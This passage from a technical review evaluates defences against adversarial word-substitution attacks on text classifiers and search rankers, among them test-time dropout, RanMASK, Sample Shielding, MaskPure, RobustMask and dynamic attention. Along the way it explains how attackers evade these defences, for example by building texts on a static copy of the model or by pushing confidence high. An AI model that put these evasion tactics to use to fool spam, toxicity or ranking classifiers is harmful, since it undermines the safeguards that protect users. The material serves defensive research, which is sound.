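| BERT, AG News | 95.1 → 93.7 | 36.8 → 50.1 | 60.9 → 45.9 | 317 → 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 95.1 → 94.2 | 41.0 → 53.3 | 56.2 → 42.8 | 336 → 717 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.1 → 91.9 | 11.9 → 49.1 | 87.2 → 47.3 | 439 → 2,759 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2 → 92.7 | 11.4 → 63.7 | 87.8 → 32.0 | 456 → 3,255 |

The gains were much larger on the film reviews. Film reviews are longer than news items, so each word matters less and noise can more easily change how the words rank in importance. The attacker also had a tighter limit on reviews, where it could change only 10% of the words, compared with 30% in a news item.

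The defence adds little running time. Classifying the whole IMDB test set took 77 seconds with it and 75 without. The defence also combines well with adversarial training. BERT trained with FreeLB, an adversarial training method, kept 49.9% accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, and adding the noise raised this to 63.2%.

Clean accuracy drops slightly more than Hoang and colleagues state. For BERT on AG News, they report a drop of 0.53 points, but the accuracies in the same table differ by 1.47 points. They seem to have calculated the drop from BERT's accuracy on the 1,000 attacked items (94.2%) instead of its accuracy on the whole test set.

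The benefit also depends on where the noise is added. For BERT on IMDB, the 49.1% comes from adding noise only to the attention output of the first token, a special marker whose vector the classifier uses to choose the label. Accuracy under attack was 30.2% with noise on the attention outputs of all tokens and 27.8% with noise on the input embeddings, both far better than 11.9%. Ordinary dropout acts on every token, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to its effect. Placement mattered less on AG News, where four of the five placements tested gave between 45.5% and 50.1%.

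### Results with dropout

Shen and colleagues tested dropout as a baseline for their own defence, which masks attention weights. They used BERT-large, with 24 layers and 336 million parameters, and GPT-2 with a classification layer on top. They turned on all of BERT's dropout at the training rate of 10% and used 1,000 texts per experiment. The texts were Amazon reviews, Twitter comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, and Enron emails to be classified as spam or legitimate.

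They considered three kinds of attacker:

1. In a query attack, the attacker reads the scores of the live classifier and succeeds as soon as one query returns the wrong label with confidence above 0.6.
2. In a dynamic transfer attack, the attacker has a private copy of the classifier with dropout on, builds the text there, and then submits it to the live one. Shen and colleagues simulated this by resubmitting the texts that had succeeded in the query attack.
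3. In a static transfer attack, the private copy has the same weights but no dropout. This could happen if the developer had built the service on a model that anyone can download.

The next table gives the results for the TextFooler attack. The last two columns show the share of already successful attack texts that also fooled the live classifier with dropout on. Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning train fewer parameters than fine-tuning. They leave BERT's weights unchanged and train a few added vectors, which prefix-tuning adds at every layer and prompt-tuning adds only at the input.

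| Model and texts | Query success, static (%) | Query success, dropout (%) | Queries per text | Built with dropout, resubmitted (%) | Built on static copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned, Amazon | 47.5 | 45.2 | 379 → 745 | 26.3 | 46.6 |
| BERT, prefix-tuned, Amazon | 78.5 | 53.2 | 270 → 684 | 23.7 | 56.2 |
| BERT, prompt-tuned, Amazon | 77.7 | 75.2 | 296 → 435 | 15.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 75.9 | 54.8 | 248 → 646 | 14.5 | 42.6 |
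| BERT, fine-tuned, Twitter | 41.7 | 49.2 | 116 → 157 | 48.9 | 69.6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Enron | 44.0 | 14.2 | 1,707 → 2,746 | 23.9 | 39.2 |

Shen and colleagues do not state the denominator of the query success rate, but it is almost certainly the number of texts classified correctly before the attack. The static fine-tuned model classified 93% of the Amazon reviews correctly, and the success rates of the three attacks against it correspond to exactly 354, 442 and 570 texts out of 930.

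Dropout increased the number of queries in all 18 combinations of these six models and three attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS). Query success fell in 15 of the combinations, but by very different amounts. For fine-tuned BERT on Amazon, it fell from 61.3% to 45.1% under PWWS and by 2.3 points under TextFooler, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On Enron, it fell by more than half under all three attacks. On Twitter, it rose under TextFooler and TextBugger.

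Shen and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that a randomised classifier reliably withstands attacks on a text only if all its random versions do, while the attacker needs just one of them to fail. But this is also true on Enron, where dropout worked best. Text length may explain the difference. Against the static model, TextFooler needed about fifteen times as many queries per text on Enron as on Twitter, which suggests that the emails were far longer. In a short comment, the attacker can try nearly every word, so scrambling its ranking of the words does little to hinder it, and the extra random draws give it more chances to succeed. In a long email, the attacker depends on the ranking to choose which words to try. No experiment has separated the two effects, and the datasets also differ in other ways.

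### Texts that succeed only once

When Shen and colleagues resubmitted the texts that had fooled the fine-tuned Amazon classifier in the query attack, only 26.3% fooled it again. The classifier's weights had not changed, but dropout had removed different units.

The stopping rule makes this likely, because the attack tries hundreds of variants and keeps the first one that gets a confident wrong label. Some variants succeed because their new words would mislead most random versions of the model, but others succeed only because of a lucky draw. If the model mislabels a variant in only 5% of draws and the attack stops on it, that variant will fail 95% of the time afterwards. The threshold of 0.6 screens out few of these lucky variants, because scores near the boundary vary widely between draws. For attacked Amazon reviews, the standard deviation of the confidence was 0.37, about thirteen times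 its value for unaltered ones.

For fine-tuned BERT on Amazon, an attacker finds a version that works once for 45.2% of correctly classified reviews, and 26.3% of those versions work again on the next submission. Multiplying the two rates gives 11.9%, or about 119 of every 1,000 reviews. Against the static model, the attacker would succeed on 475 of every 1,000, and all 475 would work again.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker's situation. If every query is a real attempt, it is 45.2%. For example, a spammer whose test message gets through the filter has already delivered it, and does not care whether it would get through again. For an attacker who prepares a text in private and has one chance to submit it, the relevant figure is 11.9%. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly will succeed more often than that.

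An attacker with a static copy also does better. The last column below is the static model's query success multiplied by the share of the resulting texts that transfer. All figures are percentages of correctly classified texts for which TextFooler finds a version that fools the live classifier on one new submission.

| Model and texts | Live classifier static | Dropout on, text built with dropout | Dropout on, text built on static copy |
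|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned, Amazon | 47.5 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| BERT, prefix-tuned, Amazon | 78.5 | 12.6 | 44.1 |
| BERT, prompt-tuned, Amazon | 77.7 | 11.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 75.9 | 7.9 | 32.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Twitter | 41.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Enron | 44.0 | 3.4 | 17.2 |

In every row, the attacker does better by building the text without noise, just as Dhillon and Carlini did better by taking gradients from the plain network. A search without noise can't end because of a lucky random draw, so the texts it finds fool the classifier more reliably. Compared with the static classifier, dropout still cuts this attacker's success by between 30% (Twitter) and 61% (Enron), but this benefit is much smaller than one would infer from the middle column.

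In one test, of an attack that uses only the predicted labels and not the scores, Hoang and colleagues tried to exclude successes that were due to chance. They ran each attacked text through the classifier five more times and counted a success only if the most frequent label was wrong. By this count, the attack succeeded on 38.1% of texts against plain BERT. With AdvFooler, it succeeded on 15.4% at the lowest of three noise levels and 5.7% at the highest.

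### Choosing the rate

In a simple procedure from Wang and colleagues, the developer first trains the network with the dropout rate that gives the best clean accuracy. The developer then decides how much clean accuracy to give up and raises the test-time rate in small steps, measuring clean accuracy and attack success at each step, until clean accuracy has fallen by that amount. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, training with dropout partly offset the accuracy lost to test-time dropout. Dhillon and colleagues warned that plain dropout can noticeably lower the accuracy of a network trained without it, which is another reason to keep dropout on during fine-tuning.

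Hoang and colleagues set the strength of their noise in the same way, with a limit of one percentage point. As they increased the noise, accuracy under attack rose at first, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Past a certain level both fell, because a classifier that makes more mistakes on unaltered texts has fewer correct answers that could survive an attack. They chose the level on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. A developer should choose it on separate held-out texts.

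For text classifiers, the training rate of 0.1 is the natural starting point. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points for four of the six models, while GPT-2 lost 1.2 points and prompt-tuned BERT gained 1.0. They did not report other dropout rates, so we don't know how much more protection a higher rate would give. The rates of 0.5 and 0.7 that worked for Wang and colleagues on images are a poor guide for transformers, because Wang and colleagues dropped units in only one layer. Anyone who goes above 0.1 should measure attack success by submitting each finished adversarial text again, and should include texts built against a copy with dropout off, because the success rate during the attack's own queries can stay flat or even rise while the texts become less likely to fool the classifier again.

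## Masking input words at random and taking a vote

With test-time dropout, an attacker can succeed through one lucky draw of the random dropout pattern, and no one can tell in advance which texts are safe. Random masking addresses both problems by taking a vote over many masked copies of a text. Changing a few words affects only the copies in which at least one of those words is still visible. Counting these copies can give certified robustness, a guarantee that changing up to a stated number of words will not alter the label.

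### The procedure

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted their method, RanMASK, from a defence for images that hides random pixels.

1. Choose a masking rate, the share of words to mask, such as 90%.
2. Fine-tune a model such as BERT or RoBERTa on the usual labelled texts, masking that share of the words at random in every training batch.
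3. When a text arrives, make many copies and mask the same share of words in each, with a new random choice every time.
4. Classify each copy.
5. Return the label with the most votes.

The method depends on both the special training and the vote. When Hoang and colleagues applied the masking to an ordinary BERT without either, its accuracy on AG News was 0% under all three attacks they used. With no defence, its accuracy under TextFooler was 36.8%.

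### Three changed words out of fifty

Suppose an attacker has changed 3 words in a text of 50. At a masking rate of 90%, each copy masks 45 words. The first changed word is among them with probability 45/50. If it is, the second is among the other 44 masked words with probability 44/49, and the third follows with probability 43/48:

$$\frac{45}{50} \cdot \frac{44}{49} \cdot \frac{43}{48} = 0.724$$

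So 72% of the copies show none of the attacker's words. Each of these is identical to a masked copy of the original text, so the classifier gives both the same label. If each copy masks only 15 words, 2% of the copies show none of the attacker's words.

| Words masked | None of the three visible (%) | One or two visible (%) | All three visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (30%) | 2.3 | 64.3 | 33.4 |
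| 30 (60%) | 20.7 | 73.5 | 5.8 |
| 40 (80%) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 |
| 45 (90%) | 72.4 | 27.6 | 0.05 |

Zeng and colleagues also expect the copies in the middle column to help. An attacker usually needs several changed words together to fool a classifier, so masking even one of them often restores the right label. At a masking rate of 30%, two thirds of the copies hide at least one changed word, so the vote may well be correct. But this depends on how current attacks work, and a stronger attack might need only one visible changed word. A guarantee can therefore rely only on the copies that show none of the changed words.

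### The certificate

Let $x$ be the original text, with $T$ words, and $x'$ an attacked version that differs from it in at most $d$ words. Each copy leaves $k$ words visible. Let $c$ be the correct label, and let $v(x)$ be the share of all possible masked copies of $x$ that the classifier labels $c$. The share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible is at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-d}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

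Here $\binom{T}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ visible words out of $T$, and $\binom{T-d}{k}$ is the number of those choices that include none of the $d$ changed words. In the example, $T = 50$, $d = 3$ and $k = 5$, so $\Delta = 1 - 0.724 = 0.276$.

The attack can change the label only of copies in which a changed word is visible. Take the masked copies of the original text that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change, and let $\beta$ be the share of them that the classifier labels $c$. At worst, the attack flips every one of these correct votes:

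$$v(x) - v(x') \le \beta \Delta$$

A label with more than half of the votes always wins. The text is therefore certified against any change of up to $d$ words if

$$v(x) - \beta \Delta > 0.5$$

Since $\beta$ is a share, it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 is always safe. In the example, the correct label then needs more than 77.6% of the votes for the text to be certified. If it has 80%, the calculation gives 0.80 − 0.276 = 0.524, and the text is certified, meaning that no replacement of any three words can change the label. If it has 75%, the result is 0.474 and the text is uncertified, although an attack might still fail.

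Zeng and colleagues replace $\beta$ with $v(x)$, a less cautious value, because the two were very close in their experiments. This lowers the required share of votes to 69%, so the text with 75% passes (0.75 × 0.724 = 0.543). However, they estimated $\beta$ for randomly chosen positions, and an attacker chooses positions deliberately. The best words to attack are those that reveal the topic or sentiment, and the classifier probably does best on copies that leave these words unmasked. In that case $\beta$ is higher than $v(x)$, and the certificate overstates the classifier's robustness. A strict guarantee requires setting $\beta$ to 1.

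At a masking rate of 30%, $\Delta$ is 0.977, and the example text can't be certified even if every copy votes for the correct label. A certificate for $d$ words requires more than half of the copies to mask all $d$. For three words out of 50, that means masking at least 40 words in each copy.

### Estimating the vote by sampling

A 50-word text with 5 visible words has 2,118,760 possible masked copies, far too many to classify, so RanMASK estimates the vote share from a random sample. If $m$ of $N$ sampled copies receive label $c$, Zeng and colleagues take the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $N - m + 1$ as a lower bound on $v(x)$. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard one for proportions. The true share lies above it with at least 95% confidence.

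Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies for each certificate. If 4,000 of them receive the correct label, the lower bound is 0.79. With $\beta = 1$, the example text remains certified, since 0.79 − 0.276 = 0.514. If the same share of only 100 copies receives the correct label, the bound is 0.72 and the certificate fails. A certificate therefore requires many more copies than an ordinary prediction, for which they used 100 in their attack experiments.

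The argument holds whether an incoming text is an original or an attacked version, which the developer does not know. If the text passes the test with $\beta = 1$, every text within $d$ words of it has the same label, including the original that an attacker may have started from.

Earlier certified defences relied on the developer knowing which synonyms the attacker would use. RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement, including misspellings, but not deleted words. It even covers replacements that reverse the meaning, so a large certificate is not always desirable for sentiment classification. For example, if a review is favourable only because of the word "great", a classifier certified against any one-word change would still label it favourable after an attacker replaced "great" with "awful".

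### What a high masking rate costs

Gietz and Kalita (2024) compare their method, *MaskPure*, with RanMASK by reprinting RanMASK's results on AG News with RoBERTa as the classifier. The median certificate is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the texts are certified.

| Masking rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certificate (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 |
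| 50 | 95.7 | 1 |
| 60 | 95.7 | 2 |
| 70 | 94.5 | 2 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 |

Raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowers clean accuracy by 5.1 points and adds four words to the median certificate. Zeng and colleagues also tried 95%, which lowered accuracy to 85.8% without raising the median.

The certificates in this table are probably all one word too high. At a masking rate of 40%, only about 40% of the copies mask any given word, so no text on AG News could be certified against even one change. The likely cause is that the algorithm Zeng and colleagues published returns the first number of words that fails the test instead of the last that passes. If their program does the same, the true medians are 0 words at 40% and 4 words at 90%. The correction does not change the trade-off, but rates of 40% and below then provide no guarantee.

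A high masking rate works on AG News because a news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, but sentiment often depends on only one or two words. On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, RanMASK's accuracy fell from 92.4% at a masking rate of 30% to 81.4% at 80%, and to 49.6% at 90%, which is no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text whose only positive word is "love". Once the rate exceeds 50%, most copies mask that word, so most of the votes are based on text that no longer shows the sentiment.

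Masking also lowers accuracy more on short texts than on long ones. On AG News items of 11 to 20 words, a masking rate of 90% leaves only one or two words visible. RanMASK classified 80.0% of these items correctly, compared with 93.1% for the undefended model. On items of more than 50 words, the gap was 4.9 points.

### Results under attack

On AG News, RanMASK with 90% masking raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 15.8% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.2%. The attack success rate, measured only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, fell from 83.2% to 39.6%. FreeLB, the adversarial training method, reached only 24.6% accuracy in the same test.

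The size of the gain depends on the rules of the attack. With BERT as the classifier, Zeng and colleagues raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 5.6% to 51.9%. Hoang and colleagues restricted the attacker more tightly and found a smaller rise, from 36.8% to 54.6%. In their test, the defence also lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, to 90.1%.

Hoang and colleagues then retrained RanMASK at a rate of 30% to see whether it could keep its robustness without losing so much clean accuracy. BERT's clean accuracy recovered to 93.5%, but its accuracy under TextFooler fell to 24.1%, below the undefended model's 36.8%. RanMASK at 30% did worse than no defence in all six combinations of two models (BERT and RoBERTa) and three attacks.

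Zeng and colleagues' own tests on AG News support the same conclusion. With voting, accuracy under attack dropped steeply as the masking rate rose from 5% to 30%, then climbed to its peak at 90%. The good results at 5% come mostly from disrupting the attack, since accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% with voting but only 13.2% when RanMASK averaged the copies' scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports a related problem, in which a model trained on randomly masked text tended to do best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew.

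Masking 30% of words can still work on longer texts. On IMDB film reviews, which average about 255 words, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 0.5% to 18.0%. Accuracy on unattacked reviews also rose, from 91.5% to 93.0%, perhaps because masking discourages the model from relying on irrelevant words. The best masking rate for one collection is therefore a poor default for another.

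Voting is also slow. In Hoang and colleagues' timing test, BERT took 75 seconds to classify the IMDB test set without RanMASK and 1,752 seconds with it, about 23 times as long. Test-time dropout needs only one pass per text.

### Sampling the text without retraining

RanMASK needs a classifier fine-tuned at the chosen masking rate. A developer who uses another company's classifier can't retrain it, but can choose which words to send it. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) proposes a method for this situation called Sample Shielding. It draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of the words, classifies every sample with the unmodified classifier and takes the majority label. It drops the other words instead of replacing them with mask symbols, so each sample is a shorter text.

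Rusert and Srinivasan provide no certificate, but RanMASK's counting argument also applies to random samples of words. Keeping 30% of the words is equivalent to masking 70%. In a 50-word text, 70% of the samples would leave out a given changed word, but only 49% would leave out both of two changed words. Sample Shielding could therefore certify such a text against at most one changed word.

The experiments used three kinds of attacker. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the TextFooler attack, with random samples of words. Without a defense, the attack reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 18.7% on AG News and from 91.3% to 1% on IMDB.

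| How the attacker builds the text | AG News (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On an unshielded copy, then submits it to the shielded classifier | 94.5 → 75.5 | 86.8 → 74.4 |
| On a shielded copy, then submits it to the shielded classifier | 88 → 81 | 85 → 80 |
| By querying the shielded classifier until one query succeeds | 88 → 48 | 81 → 18 |

The first row uses 1,000 texts and 100 samples per text. The other two use 100 texts and 30 samples per text, so small differences between rows mean little. The large gap between the last two rows comes from lucky random draws, as in Shen and colleagues' tests of dropout. Here too, the attacker does better by building the text against a copy of the model without randomness.

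Rusert and Srinivasan report attack success rates on AG News of 24% for the first row and 8% for the second, but the two rates have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the texts the unshielded classifier got right, and the 8% is a share of those the shielded classifier got right. With the shielded classifier's accuracy as the denominator for both, the rates are 20% and 8%.

Sampling whole sentences instead of words preserved more of the context that BERT relies on. On IMDB, this raised accuracy in the first setting from 74.4% to 78.1%. On AG News, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 29.6%, because a news item has too few sentences to sample from.

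One hundred samples, each 30% of the original length, contain 30 times as many words as the original text, which gives a rough idea of how much computation is needed. Fewer samples may be enough. In tests with an LSTM classifier, the benefit of extra samples levelled off at about 50 on AG News and about 90 on IMDB.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

Gietz and Kalita's method, MaskPure, also uses an ordinary classifier, but gives it complete texts. It makes 11 copies of the input and masks 30% of the tokens in each. It then fills the gaps with a BERT model fine-tuned to predict missing words in texts from the same collection, and the classifier labels the 11 filled copies. If the attacker's word is masked, BERT will probably replace it with a more usual one.

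Clean accuracy hardly suffers, since the classifier sees the kind of text on which it was trained. On AG News it stayed at about 95.6%, compared with 95.9% without the defence. Accuracy under TextFooler, which was 16.5% for the undefended model, depended on how MaskPure combined the copies:

- Averaging the scores of the 11 copies gave 53.5%.
- Reporting each label's share of the votes gave 69.3%.
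- Reporting a score of 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others gave 84.0%.

The last two methods always choose the same label for the same 11 copies, so the difference of nearly 15 points between them must come from how much the attacker can learn from the scores rather than from better classification.

Gietz and Kalita compare their results with 68.6% for RanMASK, but that figure comes from the version with 5% masking and voting, which Zeng and colleagues advise against relying on. A fairer comparison uses averaged scores for both methods, which gives 53.5% for MaskPure and 47.3% for RanMASK on BERT at 90% masking. MaskPure also keeps about four points more clean accuracy. Even this comparison is rough, because the undefended models had different accuracies under attack in the two studies.

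Filling the gaps does not enlarge the certificate. A filled copy depends only on the visible words, so RanMASK's proof still applies, but $\Delta$ depends only on how many words are masked. At the 30% rate that Gietz and Kalita used against attacks, nearly every copy of the 50-word example shows at least one of the three changed words. They report a median certificate of one word even at a rate of 10%, where each word is masked in only a tenth of the copies, which suggests that their figures have the same error as RanMASK's. At a rate of 70%, they report a clean accuracy of 93.1% and a median certificate of two words. This is no better than RanMASK at the same rate, although they used BERT rather than the stronger RoBERTa.

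Each prediction takes 11 passes through the language model and 11 through the classifier. Gietz and Kalita give no running times, but they cut their IMDB test to 100 reviews to save computation. On those reviews, the version that outputs only 1 or 0 had 64.0% accuracy under TextFooler attack, compared with 0.9% for the undefended model on the full test set.

### Protecting the top of a search ranking

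A search engine often uses a neural network to score how relevant each document is to a query. The owner of a web page can try to raise its score by changing a few words. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to this problem. It guarantees that no document ranked below position $K$ can enter the top $K$ results through a change of up to a stated number of words.

RobustMask trains the ranking model on masked passages. For each document, it then makes many masked copies, scores them on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. By the same reasoning as for RanMASK, changing $d$ words can raise a document's average by at most $\beta \Delta$, where $\beta$ is now the average score of the attacked document's copies that leave at least one changed word unmasked. The top $K$ documents are safe if the average score of the document at position $K$ exceeds that of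 the document at position $K+1$ by more than $\beta \Delta$.

Liu and colleagues print a much smaller bound because they multiply $\beta \Delta$ by the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. $\Delta$ already includes the chance of every such set, so this counts the probability twice. For a 58-word passage with 5 visible words, the extra factor is about one in 4.6 million, so almost any lead would pass.

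This casts doubt on the main certified result, which covers over 20% of the candidates in the top 10 against changes to up to 30% of their words. The attacker tries to raise $\beta$, so the only safe value to assume is $\beta = 1$. For 17 changed words in a 58-word passage, the average length in one of the paper's datasets, $\Delta$ is 0.84 even at 90% masking. The tenth document would then have to lead the eleventh by 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, which must be rare.

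The results under real attacks do not depend on the bound. Liu and colleagues tested a BERT ranker on queries from TREC DL 2019, a standard search benchmark, with at most 5% of each document changed. The table gives the attack success rate for getting into the top 10. (Their own heading calls it the defence's success rate, but their discussion makes clear that lower is better.)

| Defence | Stuffing the document with query words (%) | Word substitution (%) |
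|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| RobustMask, 30% masked | 64.3 | 38.1 |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9 | 23.8 |

These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 42 attacks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Masking hardly affected normal search results at the two lower rates. On MS MARCO, a large collection of real queries, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer was 0.343 without masking and 0.341 at a rate of 60%. Liu and colleagues' table of normal search results has no row for 90%, the rate that resisted attacks best. A ranker given only a tenth of each document may resist manipulation partly because it is less sensitive to the document's content.

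They used 50, 100 or 200 masked copies per document, and the number made little difference to normal search results. They say the method needs little computation but give no timings. Reranking 1,000 candidates with 50 copies each means computing 50,000 scores per query. They left MS MARCO out of their comparison of these settings because the tests would have taken too long. A search engine could reduce the computation by masking only the few candidates near the top.

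### Larger language models

Even one pass through a large language model takes a lot of computation, and a hundred passes per text may be impractical. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by first using a language model to pick out the most informative words and discarding the rest. It then masks random words in the shortened text and fills each gap with a synonym from WordNet or from a set of word vectors, which avoids further calls to the large model. It clusters the filled copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. Large language models classify the remaining copies, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

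The shortcuts weaken the guarantee. It covers changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text and may influence which words the first step keeps. The synonyms are also a problem because RanMASK's proof relies on masking to remove every trace of a changed word, and a synonym for the masked word still depends on that word. The original and the attacked text can then produce different copies even when all the changed words are masked. Wang and colleagues also prove that clustering enlarges the certificate if it raises the winning label's share of the votes and lowers every other label's share. That condition has to be checked by measurement for each task.

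## Masking selected words or attention weights

Random masking hides most of a text because the developer doesn't know which words an attacker has changed. A developer who could guess those words would only need to weaken a few of them, ideally in one or a few passes instead of a hundred. Researchers have tried to identify them by how much attention a token receives from the rest of the text and by how sensitive the classifier's loss is to it.

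### Attention in attacked texts

Shen and colleagues based their defence, dynamic attention, on two experiments. In the first, they took the five tokens that received the most attention in each of BERT's last six layers, joined them into an artificial sentence and classified it. They did this for Amazon reviews before and after a TextFooler attack, and the classifier's confidence differed by 0.38 on average. It differed by only 0.19 between clean reviews and copies with 10% of their words masked at random. For Twitter comments, the difference was 0.52 with the attack and 0.006 with random masking.

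They concluded that an attack shifts attention to irrelevant tokens. But the artificial sentences can include words the attacker chose because they mislead this classifier, so the confidence could differ even if attention had stayed on the same positions.

The second experiment is stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues took attacked texts that had fooled the classifier, kept the attacker's wording, and replaced the attention weights in every layer with those from the original text. The table shows how many of these texts the classifier then labelled correctly.

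| BERT model | TextBugger (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 87.0 | 90.6 | 87.3 |
| Prefix-tuned | 82.6 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| Prompt-tuned | 94.1 | 95.7 | 100.0 |

The test covers only texts whose tokens line up one to one with the original's, and the samples may be small (29 out of 32 texts would give 90.6%). The original weights also contain information about the original text, which a real defence would not have. Still, the attacked words seem to cause much of the harm by changing the attention weights.

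This may not hold for other tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on language models solving school mathematics problems with typing errors. The errors cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 34 points. Restoring the clean attention weights cut accuracy by about another 14 points, while restoring both the weights and the token embeddings recovered about 24 points. Restoring attention alone clearly harmed accuracy in three of the four models tested.

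Their explanation is that attention to the right position doesn't help if the word there is wrong. A mathematics problem usually states each number once, so a model that attends closely to a corrupted number gets the wrong value. In a product review, a near-synonym keeps most of the original word's meaning, so a sentiment classifier can still use it. Correcting attention is therefore more likely to help with classification under word substitution.

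### How dynamic attention works

A deployed classifier has no clean text from which to copy attention weights. Dynamic attention therefore weakens whichever tokens receive the most attention. Write $a_t(i,j)$ for the weight that head $t$ gives to token $j$ when it updates the vector of token $i$. In each layer, the method does the following:

1. Add up the attention each token receives, over all heads and all tokens that attend to it: $s_j = \sum_t \sum_i a_t(i,j)$.
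2. Draw a random whole number $m$ from a range that depends on the length of the text.
3. Pick the $m$ tokens with the highest $s_j$, leaving out special markers such as those at the start and end of the text.
4. Multiply every weight on these tokens by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and continue as usual.

With $\beta = 0$, the chosen tokens pass nothing to the other tokens in that layer. The residual connection still carries their own vectors forward. Unlike dropout, the formula does not scale up the remaining weights. In the earlier example of a head with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, masking the first token leaves a total weight of 0.3.

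For fine-tuned BERT, Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 and drew $m$ from the range 10% to 20% of the text's length. An attacked Amazon review beginning with "Grande" has 36 tokens, so $m$ is between 3 and 7. They list the tokens masked in two of the 24 layers during one run. In layer 22, $m$ was 7, and the method masked "Grande", "these", "straps" and four punctuation marks. In layer 24, $m$ was 6, and it masked "home", four punctuation marks and "ii", the first piece of the misspelt "iike". The classifier then labelled the review correctly.

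Each of these layers masked only one piece of the attacker's text, and 8 of the 13 masked tokens were punctuation. High attention is evidently only a rough guide to which words an attacker has changed, but also masking a few punctuation marks probably does little harm.

Redrawing $m$ in every layer and every run makes the classifier random. Shen and colleagues say that if $m$ were fixed, an attacker would move on to words with less attention, using a few more queries. But the method is much less random than dropout. In the 36-token review, each layer always masks its three most attended tokens. It masks the fourth with probability 4/5, the fifth with 3/5, the sixth with 2/5 and the seventh with 1/5.

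### Results against dropout

The next table compares the defences for fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews under the TextFooler attack. The last two columns give shares of texts that had already fooled either the live classifier or a static copy once.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Query success (%) | Resubmitted to the live classifier (%) | Built on static copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 47.5 | 100 | 100 |
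| Dynamic attention | 93.1 | 52.9 | 24.8 | 33.5 |
| Dropout | 93.2 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 46.6 |
| Both | 92.3 | 50.9 | 12.9 | 31.7 |

Multiplying the rates as before gives the attacker's chance of success with one new submission. An attacker who builds texts on a static copy succeeds on 15.9% of correctly classified reviews against dynamic attention, 22.1% against dropout and 15.1% against both. Adding dropout to dynamic attention helps little here, stopping only 8 more of the 442 attacked texts. It helps more if the attacker builds texts on a copy with the same defence, when the chance of success is 13.1% against dynamic attention, 11.9% against dropout and 6.6% against both.

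Shen and colleagues tested six models against three attacks, using texts built to mislead a static copy of the model. In 17 of the 18 combinations, fewer of these texts misled models using dynamic attention than models using dropout. The texts contain words that reliably mislead the static model, and dropout leaves most of those words' influence in place, while dynamic attention can remove it.

When successful adversarial texts were resubmitted, however, dropout did better in 14 of the 18 combinations, so the 24.8% in the table is an exception. With prompt-tuned BERT under the TextFooler attack, 51.4% of texts worked again against dynamic attention and only 15.2% against dropout. This is probably because dynamic attention is less random, so fewer texts succeed against it by chance. Its lower randomness also makes it more stable than dropout when an attacker submits one text many times.

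Dynamic attention is a weaker defence against direct query attacks. It increased the number of queries in all 18 combinations, but the attack success rate rose in 7. TextBugger and TextFooler succeeded more often against both fine-tuned BERT on Amazon and GPT-2, and all three attacks succeeded more often against the Twitter classifier. Dropout gave a lower query attack success rate than dynamic attention in 13 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were mostly on prompt-tuned BERT, where dynamic attention reduced TextFooler's success rate from 77.7% to 65.6% and dropout reduced it only to 75.2%. On Enron emails, both defences cut it from 44% to about 15%.

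Shen and colleagues chose the settings partly by testing them on Amazon reviews that had been attacked using a static model, so the results may overstate how well the defense works against that kind of attack. But the settings also worked on other texts. When they ran the Amazon classifier on Yelp business reviews, 35.2% of the texts TextFooler built using a static model fooled dynamic attention and 47.7% fooled dropout, similar to the rates on Amazon reviews.

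An attacker can fool these defences more often by using texts that the static fine-tuned model mislabels with high confidence. Of the texts it mislabelled with confidence below 0.65, 13% also fooled dynamic attention. Of those it mislabelled with confidence above 0.95, 43% fooled dynamic attention and 68% fooled dropout. A test that stops each attack as soon as it succeeds on the static model will therefore overstate how well either defence works against an attacker who continues until that model's confidence is high.

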